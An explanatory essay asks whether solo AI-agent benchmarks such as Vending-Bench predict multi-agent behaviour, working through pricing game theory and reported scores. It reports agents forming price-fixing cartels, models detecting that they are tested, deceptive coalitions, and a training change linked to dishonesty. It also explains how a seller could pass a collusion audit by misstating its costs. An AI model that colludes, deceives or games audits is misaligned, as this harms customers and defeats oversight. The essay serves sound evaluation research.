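# Do single-agent benchmarks predict how AI systems behave among others?

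## What a solo test measures and what changes when others act

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work towards an assigned goal over many steps. Developers mostly test agents with single-agent benchmarks, or solo tests, in which one agent gets a task, such as fixing a program or running a small shop, and a score for the result. In actual use, many agents will work among other agents and people, who react to their actions. Researchers disagree about how well solo scores predict what happens in those settings.

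An agent that runs a vending machine checks each day what has sold, orders more cans and sets prices. If there is no other machine in the building, its profit depends on how well it judges demand and keeps track of its stock. If another agent runs a machine next to it, customers can buy there when the first agent raises its prices. When the first agent cuts its prices, the other may cut its prices too. The first agent can also message the other and propose that both keep prices high. It is still the same model with the same tools, but it has options it didn't have alone, and its old options have different results.

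Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on business tasks, runs simulations in which agents work alone or compete with each other. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the solo version, in which one agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The news site Futurism reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 in that version, but formed a price-fixing cartel when it competed with other agents at the same location. Nobody could have predicted the cartel from the solo earnings, because that version had no competitors to collude with.

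### What goes into an agent and its score

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop, planning how to make progress, acting with the tools it has, and observing the outcome. A chatbot that answers one question and stops isn't an agent by this definition. A model can't run the loop by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and feeds the results back in. A benchmark score therefore applies to the model and harness together. Two copies of one model running side by side with separate histories count as two agents.

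Running a vending machine is an operational task, in which an agent manages something over time, such as stock, prices or orders. Mistakes accumulate in these tasks, unlike in exam questions. An agent that forgets an order in March has less money to work with in April. This is one reason Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. The headline score on Vending-Bench 2 is an average over five runs, so it can hide one terrible run among four good ones.

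An agent's capability, meaning what it can do when it tries, is also distinct from its conduct, meaning what it chooses to do, including whether it lies, helps, or makes deals at someone else's expense. An agent that could organise a cartel but declines has the same capability as one that goes ahead. Profit mostly measures capability, and it measures conduct only where bad behaviour happens to cost money.

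### The difference in notation

Call the agent's policy π. A policy is a rule that turns everything the agent has seen so far into its next action. Call the environment M: the rules that fix what happens after each action and how much reward r the agent collects. The solo score over T steps is then

V(π) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, when π acts in M.

The test environment M is the same for every model, so each agent gets a single score, V(π), that we can use to rank agents. M can include other characters. For example, Vending-Bench 2 has suppliers who negotiate, some of them adversarial, but they are part of the test and have no score of their own to maximise.

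With several agents, each has its own policy. Write πᵢ for the policy of agent i and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else, who are agent i's co-players. Agent i's payoff is

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

When other agents also act, a score depends on both the tested agent and its co-players, so the tested agent has no score until the co-players are specified.

A toy example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a can costs the seller $1. At a price of $3, 60 people a day buy one; at $2, 80 people do. If there are two machines, everyone goes to the cheaper one, and equal prices split the customers evenly. Agent A always charges $3 and agent B always charges $2. Their profits over 30 days depend on who is next door:

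| | No rival | Rival always charges $3 | Rival always charges $2 | Rival starts at $3, then copies yesterday's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A ($3) | $3,600 | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |
| Agent B ($2) | $2,400 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $1,240 |

Agents A and B each behave the same way in every column. A easily wins the solo test but loses to B when placed next to either of the stubborn rivals. A wins again next to the copycat, because the copycat punishes B's low price from the second day onwards.

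Each column is itself a solo test, because if the co-players' policies are fixed, you can fold them into the environment and get a new M. But each set of co-players gives a different M, and the set changes whenever the shop next door updates its software. A tester can average over some collection of co-players, but the average then depends on the collection as well as on the agent, and choosing that collection is a difficult part of test design.

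Sometimes results depend not only on which agents are present but also on the order in which they act. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, examines systems in which agents handle a case one after another. With Llama 3B, a small model, approval rates varied by up to 59 percentage points depending on the order. The paper concludes that for such systems "there is no single accuracy or fairness number to report", only a spread of results over the possible orders.

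### Three meanings of "predict"

When people ask whether solo scores predict behaviour in company, they can mean quite different things.

The question may be about how models rank. If model X beats model Y alone, will X also beat Y among others? A buyer choosing between two products wants to know this. To answer it, you need scores from both kinds of test for a good number of models, so you can compare the rankings.

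The question may be about the level of performance. A shop owner who is budgeting needs to know whether the agent will make $3,600 or $1,800. Levels can fall without changing the rankings, for instance if every model earns half as much once it has to share the customers. Comparing levels takes care, because a drop in profit may only mean that each agent had fewer customers, in which case even a perfect agent would have earned less.

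Or they may be asking about conduct, meaning whether an agent that behaved honestly alone will behave honestly among others. A good answer on ranking doesn't settle this, because the model that earns the most alone might also earn the most among rivals by fixing prices. Collusion doesn't always show in the profits. In the toy example, a lone seller who charges $3 is doing good business. Two neighbouring sellers who both charge $3 might have arrived at that price independently or agreed on it. Each makes a profit of $60 a day either way, so someone has to read their messages to find out which happened.

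### Kinds of setting, and how they fail

How much the other agents matter depends on their goals. In a cooperative setting, all the agents have the same goal, like two vending machines whose owner cares only about their combined profit. In a purely competitive setting, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Almost all other settings are mixed-motive, meaning the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two rival vending machines compete for customers, but both lose from a price war.

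Pure competition between two players is the easiest case for a tester. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains, an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A designer can therefore build a strong player without knowing who it will meet. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal chances will break even on average against anyone.

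Driving is different. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. A driver who always keeps left gets 1 in a country where others keep left, but 0 where they keep right. Flipping a coin guarantees a driver an average of only ½, while any shared convention would give both drivers 1.

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three types, based on the agents' objectives and whether they are meant to cooperate.

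*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. In a small experiment in the report, researchers gave two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on the rules for emergency vehicles. One copy learned the US rule of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Each copy could presumably have passed a solo test on its own country's rules, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The researchers built in the conflict and the models are old, so the failure rate doesn't show how often current agents would fail.

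The report uses *conflict* to mean cooperation failures in mixed-motive settings, including wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Formally, an outcome counts as conflict if it lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse.

*Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, typically because a third party pays for it. Price-fixing is the textbook case.

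The toy example shows that the last two labels depend on whose welfare you count. If both machines charge $2, each makes $40 a day, and if both charge $3, each makes $60. If you count only the sellers, charging $2 is a failure to cooperate. But customers are worse off at $3, because 60 of them pay a dollar more and another 20 go without a drink. An agreement to move from $2 to $3 would therefore raise both agents' scores while creating an externality, a harm to people whom the scores leave out.

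### Two answers

One reason to expect solo tests to predict behaviour among others is that general ability and good training may carry over. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest version of this argument in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, as a counter-argument to their own view. It holds that models improve predictably with more size, data and computing power, and that some abilities may appear without anyone training for them, so skill at dealing with others should arrive as a by-product of general improvement.

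A plausible explanation is that a language model receives a rival's price cut as text in its context, just as it would a weather report or news of a late delivery. A model that is good at working out what is going on from context should therefore be good at working out what a rival is up to. Weis, Wołczyk, Nasser and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained sequence models, the broad family that includes language models, and found that the agents learned to adapt to a co-player within a single episode, without built-in assumptions about how the co-player learns. But they trained the agents against a diverse range of co-players, so the result doesn't show that solo training would have been enough.

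Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that miscoordination should become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. When agents share a goal and can talk, one can simply announce what it will do and the rest can follow.

The argument for expecting conduct to carry over from solo tests is that an honest model should stay honest in any setting. A supporter could cite Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers a newer Anthropic model in both the solo simulation and the one with rivals. Andon Labs judged the model a step forward in alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. It still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors had.

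Others argue that groups need their own tests. Hu and colleagues dispute the idea that a model learns to interact well as a by-product of learning alone. They reply that a good move with one partner can be a bad move with another, so there is no fixed standard of good interaction for a model to learn alone. They also compared 41 openly available models on solo benchmarks and on questions about other people's beliefs, emotions and coordination. Models with higher solo scores tended to score higher on coordination, but models with similar solo scores often differed a lot on it. All the tests were question-and-answer, so no model in the study interacted with another.

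Others argue that some failures can't be found in any single agent. According to Reid and colleagues, failures in multi-agent systems "do not decompose across individual agents", and whoever governs these systems has to look at the whole. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. It constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe once connected, so checking each agent separately can't certify the pair, though it concedes that a system of agents, taken as a whole, is just a bigger agent. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates behaviour that arises between one agent and its tools, such as scheming, from behaviour that needs several agents. It suggests that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone may form them in certain kinds of network.

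Much of the disagreement is over whether the problem is a lack of ability. If it is, better models should fix it. But Hammond and colleagues point out that in conflict and collusion, the agents' own objectives can diverge from the outcome people want, and then a more capable agent may make things worse.

The two camps should also expect different results when several models are tested alone and in groups. On the carry-over view, the gap between solo and group behaviour should shrink as the models improve. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Anthropic models on tasks that forced a choice between safety and business goals. Teams did worse on safety than single agents in most of the tests, and the gap showed no clear trend with capability. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. The researchers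 conclude that solo evaluations don't let an operator forecast how a team of the same model will behave. A defender of carry-over could point to the study's finding that teams returned most reliably to solo behaviour when one agent had explicit responsibility for safety and the whole team had a written safety specification. On that reading, the models were already disposed to behave safely, and the team's division of labour had interfered.

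## Theory: when a good solo score can go with harmful conduct

Simple arithmetic can settle part of this disagreement without running a model. A market with two sellers shows how an agent that scores well alone can do harm when it acts among others, and why its solo score may not predict that harm.

### Two sellers, competing and colluding

Suppose two sellers offer similar drinks, and each drink costs the seller $2. If seller i charges pᵢ and its rival charges pⱼ, seller i sells

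qᵢ = 10 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ

drinks a day on average. When a seller raises its own price by $1, it loses two sales. When the rival raises its price by $1, the seller gains one. The drinks aren't identical, so a small price difference moves only some of the customers, unlike the earlier vending machine example, where everyone went to the cheaper machine. Choné and Linnemer (2020), in *Linear demand systems for differentiated goods*, trace demand curves of this kind to a business game that Martin Shubik and Richard Levitan worked on at IBM in the 1960s. Economists still use them, largely because they give exact answers that you can work out by hand.

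Seller i's daily profit is its margin times its sales:

(pᵢ − 2)(10 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ).

To find the best price while the rival's price stays put, set the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero. That gives 14 − 4pᵢ + pⱼ = 0, or

pᵢ = (14 + pⱼ)/4.

Economists call this the best response. If both sellers follow it, prices settle where each one is the best response to the other. Setting both prices to p gives 3p = 14, so each seller charges $4.67, sells 5.33 drinks and earns $14.2. Neither can earn more by changing its price alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Economists call $4.67 the competitive price in this market.

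If the sellers agree on a common price p, each sells 10 − p drinks and earns a profit of (p − 2)(10 − p). That profit is highest when p is halfway between 2 and 10, so they charge $6, and each sells 4 drinks and earns $16.

Each seller has a reason to break the pact. If the rival charges $6, the best response is to charge (14 + 6)/4 = $5. A seller who drops to $5 sells 6 drinks and earns $18 instead of $16, while the partner still charging $6 sells 3 and earns $12. If they met only once, the pact would probably collapse. But if they meet every day, the betrayed partner can go back to competing, and then the seller who cheated earns $14.20 a day instead of $16. Two days of competing cost that seller more than the $2 gained by cheating.

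*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under game theory's folk theorems, threats of punishment can make any pair of prices an equilibrium in a repeated pricing game, as long as both sellers earn at least their competitive profit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on price collusion among language models, cites theory and laboratory experiments showing that such equilibria are harder to sustain with more sellers.

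### What the customers lose

Consumer surplus is what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. At a shared price p, each seller sells 10 − p drinks, so sales stop when the price reaches $10. The surplus from each seller's drinks is therefore the area of a right triangle whose base and height are both 10 − p, and the two areas add up to (10 − p)². This is 5.33², or 28.4, when the sellers compete and 4², or 16, when they collude.

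Total surplus, the sum of both sellers' profits and their customers' surplus, falls by about 16%, from 56.9 under competition to 48 under the cartel. Customers lose $3.50 for every dollar the sellers gain. A tester who looked only at profit would still rate each cartel member 12.5% higher than an honest competitor.

The exact figures depend on the demand curve, so the 16% should not be taken as an estimate for real markets. Choné and Linnemer show that with linear demand and constant unit costs, a monopoly that controls all the goods always produces three quarters of the greatest possible surplus. Here that is 48 out of the 64 that would result if both drinks sold at cost. Bos and Vermeulen (2020), in *On the Microfoundation of Linear Oligopoly Demand*, warn that welfare figures like these are sensitive to assumptions about the buyers behind the curve.

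The customers' loss is an externality, a harm the score leaves out, and a single agent can cause it too. An agent that sets the prices of both drinks and is told to maximise profit will charge $6 for each, for the same reason the cartel did. It gets the best possible solo score, 32, and the customers are as badly off as they were under the cartel.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) generalise this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several things, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the agent's objective covers only some of them. They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges, everything outside the objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to those things could be used to raise the score.

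Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens whichever two of the four the designers choose.

They also prove that people can end up worse off without limit if two conditions hold. First, no achievable gain in some things can make up for an unlimited loss of another. Second, the things missing from the objective must be able to decrease far enough. The drink market doesn't meet the second condition, because customers who dislike the price can decline to buy, so their surplus can't go below zero. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that even a slightly wrong objective can be catastrophic, but the proof uses an unnatural objective. The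 paper says that most natural objectives that closely track human values are likely to be fine.

### A test with nobody to collude with

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent would join a cartel. The tester puts the agent in the drink market and, for simplicity, fixes the rival's price at $4.67.

An honest competitor calculates its best response as (14 + 4.67)/4, or $4.67, and earns $14.2. An agent willing to join a cartel has no partner to reward or punish here, because the rival's price is fixed, and charging $6 would only lose sales. It therefore also charges $4.67, and the two agents get the same score.

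Choosing a different fixed price doesn't help. If the tester sets the rival's price at the cartel level of $6, both agents charge $5 and earn $18, so the agent that would collude looks like a keen competitor.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, makes the same point about pricing algorithms in general. If demand is static, meaning that the chance of a sale at each price stays the same from round to round, an algorithm that learns to best respond is indistinguishable from a good one. Any further requirements for a good algorithm become apparent only when the market reacts.

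A more complete metric doesn't fix this either, as you can see by scoring four situations on both profit and total surplus:

| Situation | Profit per tested seller | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Honest competitor, rival fixed at $4.67 | 14.2 | 56.9 |
| Would-be colluder, rival fixed at $4.67 | 14.2 | 56.9 |
| Two honest competitors | 14.2 | 56.9 |
| Two colluders | 16 | 48 |

In the solo test, the two agents have the same values in both columns. When each agent meets others of its own kind, the colluders look better on profit. You need both a second agent and the wider metric to see the harm.

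A good solo score can go with harmful conduct for two reasons. First, the score can omit harm to other people. A better metric fixes this, even in a solo test. For example, a tester could report total surplus alongside profit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, letting the objective refer to everything people value also works, as does letting people update the objective as the situation changes. Second, the test can give the system no opportunity to act harmfully. No metric can fix this, because a metric can only score what happened.

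This holds well beyond pricing. A test covers only some situations, and two policies that agree in all of them produce the same records, so any score calculated from those records is also the same. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this for models that can pick up clues that they are being tested. Colluding takes even less skill, because the agent only has to notice whether there is anyone to collude with.

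The theorem shows what a test can't prove, but not what is likely. Someone who believes that honesty carries over can still argue that a model that behaved well in a thousand varied solo tests will probably behave well next to a rival. That might be right, but the argument rests on an assumption about how models generalise, which the solo scores can't confirm.

### Can a cleverer solo test get round this?

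To find a better sign of collusion than profit, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes auditing sellers by their "calibrated regret". This is roughly how much more a seller would have earned, for each price it used, by charging some other price on those occasions. A cartel member charging $6 next to a $6 rival has a regret of $2 a day, because $5 would have earned it $18 instead of $16. A competitor charging $4.67 has a regret of zero.

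This is an improvement because an auditor can spot a cartel from one seller's data, but the data still has to come from a market that includes the colluding rival. If the rival's price is fixed at $4.67, a seller that would otherwise collude has no regret either. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a seller can also pass the audit by pretending its costs are higher than they are. In the drink market, claiming a cost of $4 instead of $2 would be enough, because $6 is the best response to $6 for a seller with a cost of $4.

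A solo test could also script a rival that reacts, for example by copying the agent's price from the day before, like the copycat in the vending machine example. An agent that plans ahead will see that any price it holds soon becomes the rival's price too, so it will move to $6 and earn $16 a day. An agent that only best-responds to the rival's current price will drift towards $4.67 and earn about $14.20 a day. The two agents now behave differently.

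So "no occasion" applies to some solo tests more than others, because a tester can build some occasions in. They could also let the agent message the scripted rival and see whether the agent proposes a deal. But the results would need careful interpretation, because the agent with the higher price scores higher, and it's debatable whether that agent did anything wrong when nobody agreed to anything. The script also covers only the opportunities its designer thought of, whereas a real rival might suggest splitting up the customers, lie about its costs, or break the deal in the second week.

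Some recent guidance therefore calls for testing agents together as well as separately. Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents in the configuration in which they will run, since failures that come from interaction often take many rounds to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise tells deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when each agent has been judged safe on its own.

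### High prices without a pact

Harm can also come from agents that, unlike the one discussed so far, have no intention of colluding.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study sellers that use a simple pricing rule. Each seller ignores its rival, fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, and charges the price that would be most profitable if sales followed that line.

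In a solo test with a fixed rival, this causes no problem. The agent tries a few prices, finds that it loses two sales for each dollar it adds, and correctly settles on $4.67. But when two of these agents compete, their prices can start to rise and fall in step. When both go up by a dollar, each seller loses only one sale, because it loses two from its own increase and gains one from its rival's. If the prices move perfectly together, each agent estimates its demand curve as 10 − p. The best price on that curve is $6, which is the cartel price, and the agents reach it without exchanging messages, making threats or planning to collude.

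How far prices rise depends on where the sellers start. Under the theorem, the two sellers in the drink market end up at $6 if their early trial prices have the same average and that average is below $4.67 or above $6. If the average is in between, prices stay there. This result holds in the limit of long runs with very little random variation in the trial prices. More variation moves prices back towards the competitive level, and Baek and colleagues cite two other studies in which sellers that kept varying their prices independently ended up competing normally. Prices above the competitive level are therefore possible, but not inevitable, when agents that pass a solo test sell in the same market.

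Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found another way that prices can stay high. One seller uses a learning algorithm that is guaranteed, in the long run, to do about as well as if it had always charged the best single price. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything. Neither can threaten the other, yet prices can stay close to the monopoly level. They argue that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to widen to include such cases. Hartline disagrees, arguing that collusion requires both parties to be complicit and that only the seller with the fixed distribution is behaving non-competitively here.

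I think Hartline has the better of the argument about the word.

Customers pay the same high price whatever it is called, though, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the view that the harm comes from the price itself, not from the policy or algorithm behind it. A tester who screened out agents willing to collude would not stop either of these cases. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, there is already substantial evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice.

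### When a solo result should carry over

There are also settings where theory gives good reasons to trust a solo score.

The easiest case is a separable task, where nothing the other agents do affects the tested agent's result. In the earlier notation, uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = V(πᵢ) for every set of co-players. If demand doesn't depend on the rival's price, so that qᵢ = 10 − 2pᵢ, the best price is $3.50 whatever the rival charges, which also maximises the sellers' combined profit. Solo scores and rankings then stay exactly the same when other agents are present, and the sellers would gain nothing by agreeing on prices.

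Real tasks are rarely perfectly separable, but nearly separable ones should behave almost as well. If the rival's price has a tenth of its original effect on sales, so that qᵢ = 10 − 2pᵢ + 0.1pⱼ, competitors charge $3.59 and a cartel charges $3.63. Colluding raises profits by less than 0.1%, compared with 12.5% before.

The assumption that agents are separate needs checking, because they may have a hidden connection. Two agents that manage separate shops can affect each other if they order from the same supplier and it runs short. Firms in a supply chain are connected by design, since one firm's orders are the next firm's demand, and small swings in orders can grow as they pass along the chain.

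Two-player zero-sum games, which are purely competitive, are another good case, because optimal play guarantees at least a fixed average result, called the game's value, against any opponent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) suggests that this is why programs trained only against other programs could beat human experts at games like Go. A human opponent's mistakes only improve the program's position, whereas a human partner's mistakes can hurt them both.

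But the guarantee holds only for optimal play, and a high score doesn't prove that a player's strategy is optimal. Somebody who always plays rock will win every round against a scripted opponent that always plays scissors, but lose every round to one that always plays paper. Exploitability is a better measure. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, describes it as how much a player loses on average to an opponent that responds perfectly to its strategy. A tester who wants to rely on the guarantee has to search for the opponent that the player loses to most heavily.

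The guarantee can also disappear when a third player joins, even if the payoffs still add up to a constant. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example in which one player can relax or defend, and two others can attack that player or each other. If the two attackers attack each other, the first player can safely relax, and no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. If they are replaced by two new players who both attack the first, relaxing becomes a serious mistake.

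MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's "vulnerability" as the gap between its expected result and its worst result against new co-players. They prove that vulnerability is limited if the game can nearly be broken down into two-player constant-sum games and strategies that are stable in the whole game are also close to stable in each two-player game. Their experiments on a small version of poker suggest that this may be why programs trained against themselves do well at multiplayer poker.

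The drink market has no such protection, because it isn't zero-sum. A seller that charges $4.67 earns $14.2 against a competitor that charges the same, but only $7.1 against a new rival that sells at cost, $2. The seller's vulnerability to rivals that never sell below cost is therefore half its expected profit.

Finally, an agent needs some skills, such as keeping track of its stock, whether or not other agents are present. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues similarly that every multi-agent system is exposed to the ways a single agent can fail, as well as to failures that come from interaction. In the drink market, an agent that misjudges demand badly enough to charge $8 sells nothing whether its rival charges $4.67 or $6.

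A bad solo score may therefore be more informative than a good one. If an agent lacks a skill that every setting requires, there is reason to expect it to fail among other agents too, whereas an agent that has the skill could still fail for other reasons. But other agents can sometimes make up for the weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that several agents can correct each other's errors by voting or averaging their answers, so an agent that is unreliable alone may still be useful in a group.

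## Running a simulated business alone: what Vending-Bench reveals

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine on their own. Every part of the job was easy, but early AI agents were surprisingly bad at it. Backlund and Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, wanted to measure long-term coherence, meaning whether an agent can keep doing easy things sensibly for months of simulated time. Both the current solo simulation and the version with rivals grew out of this test.

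### How the first version worked

The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. If it couldn't pay for ten days in a row, it was bankrupt and the run ended.

To get products to sell, the agent searched the web for popular items and wholesalers near its address, then emailed the wholesalers. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote their replies using real information about each supplier, and the agent received them the next day. An order had to include the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrived a few days later, and the agent got an email once they were in storage.

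The agent couldn't do physical tasks itself, so it sent instructions to a sub-agent that stood in for a human or robot helper. The sub-agent could fill the machine, collect the cash and change the prices. Because the sub-agent only carried out orders, Vending-Bench was still a single-agent test.

The simulation calculated sales from a simple model of demand. GPT-4o gave each product a normal daily sales figure, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. The simulation then adjusted sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and added random noise.

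Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a drink costs the agent $1, sells 10 a day at a reference price of $2.50, and has an elasticity of −2. Raising the price by 20% to $3 cuts sales by 40% to 6, for a daily profit of $12. The profit is $15 at $2.50 and $14 at $2, where the agent sells 14 drinks. The best price is about $2.38, and a patient agent can find it by trial and error. The calculation doesn't include a rival's price, so pricing here is a separable task.

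In most runs, the agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word). To keep anything older, it had to save it in a scratchpad, a store for labelled facts, or a database that it could search by meaning.

A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours of real time. The score was the agent's net worth at the end: its cash, any cash still in the machine, and its unsold stock at the wholesale price.

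### Able agents that lost the thread

Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did the same job for five hours through a text interface. These are some of the results:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
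| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Only two models beat the human on average, and four finished with less than the $500 they started with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four, so a cautious owner might reasonably have picked o3-mini, even though its average was less than half of Sonnet's.

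Vending-Bench has only one human run, so nobody can say how much people's results vary. Backlund and Petersson argue that they would vary much less than the models' results, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they repeated the task. That's plausible, but the participant's estimate is one person's opinion of their own business skills.

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the remaining units of each product, calculated average daily sales, and found that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the human never spotted. In its shortest run, the same model treated an undelivered order as delivered, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business after about 18 simulated days. When the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime.

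Most of the collapses began when the agent assumed that goods would arrive by the morning of their expected delivery date and told the sub-agent to load them. The sub-agent reported an error because the delivery came later in the day. A person would have waited or checked again, but Claude 3.5 Haiku accused its supplier of keeping the money and, over the following weeks, shortened the deadlines in its ultimatums from 30 days to one second.

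Limited memory does not explain very well why the models' sales stopped. If a full memory were the cause, sales should have stopped around the time it filled up. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after that point on average, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before it. GPT-4o mini also did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory.

All these models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it separates knowing how to do each part of a job from doing the whole job reliably.

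### The second version and its scores

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, the year-long version, in November 2025. The agent still starts with $500. Epoch AI lists adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds among the additions. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the design, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, and the agent can't reverse payments.

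The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock no longer counts, so to score well an agent also has to avoid stocking up in December. This change alone makes the new scores hard to compare with the old ones, and the longer run and dishonest suppliers make it harder.

The top score has roughly doubled since the launch. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (February 2026), a post on the unofficial blog Claude World, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten the previous record, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The figures for the next two Claude models come from the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Opus 4.8. In July 2026, the Japanese site TechFeed, summarising a RuntimeWire article, reported that Claude Opus 5 had taken first place with $11,182.

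| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max effort | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | $5,787 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | $2,992 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

"Effort" is a setting that affects how much the model reasons before it acts. The higher setting raised Opus 4.7's score by almost $3,000 and lowered Opus 4.8's by almost as much, so scores need to be listed with the effort setting as well as the model name.

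Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by only about 2%. With five runs each, and given how widely runs varied in the first version of Vending-Bench, that could easily be luck. The gap between either of them and Opus 4.8 is less likely to be luck.

### Why Opus 4.8 did badly

Anthropic found Opus 4.8 better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all its capability tests, which included programming, research and office work. But at max effort on Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.8 finished with little more than a quarter of Opus 4.7's balance. General ability didn't carry over from one solo test to another here, which weakens the case for expecting it to carry over from solo tests to groups.

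The balance alone can't explain why an agent earned so little, so someone has to read what the agent did. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending benchmark, makes the same criticism of final outcomes in general. It lists several other simulated shops, from supermarkets to online stores, and notes that most such tests still judge the agent mainly by its accumulated economic result.

Andon Labs did this for Opus 4.8 and found trouble with almost every skill that the test requires.

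Opus 4.8 was much easier to scam than Opus 4.7, and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it spent over $9,000 on a supplier's "membership", more than its reported final balance at either effort level.

Opus 4.8 also negotiated poorly, accepting supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained. In the made-up example above, paying $2 for the drink instead of $1 would cut the margin at the reference price from $1.50 to 50 cents, so the higher purchase price alone would eliminate two-thirds of the profit.

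Opus 4.8 also managed stock poorly, often leaving the machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. The notes meant to help it stay coherent grew to a dozen overlapping entries, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

There are two explanations for this, and both could be true.

Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned too much. Its reasoning takes up space in a limited context, and when the context fills up, the system compacts the history into a shorter version, which can lose details each time. At max effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort and went through more than twice as many compactions. This would explain why its balance was nearly twice as high at the lower setting. It doesn't contradict the earlier finding about memory, because repeatedly shortening the history is a different problem from reaching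 the context limit.

Anthropic explained that it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It concluded that this training had also contributed to dishonesty, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8. The new model was more susceptible to scammers and worse at getting good deals.

At max effort the two models' scores are $7,945 apart, but at high effort, where Opus 4.8 compacted much less, they are $2,184 apart. Too much reasoning could therefore explain most of the gap at max effort, but something else must explain the rest. The missing training is a good candidate, though Anthropic gives no figures that isolate its effect, and other things may have changed between the two models.

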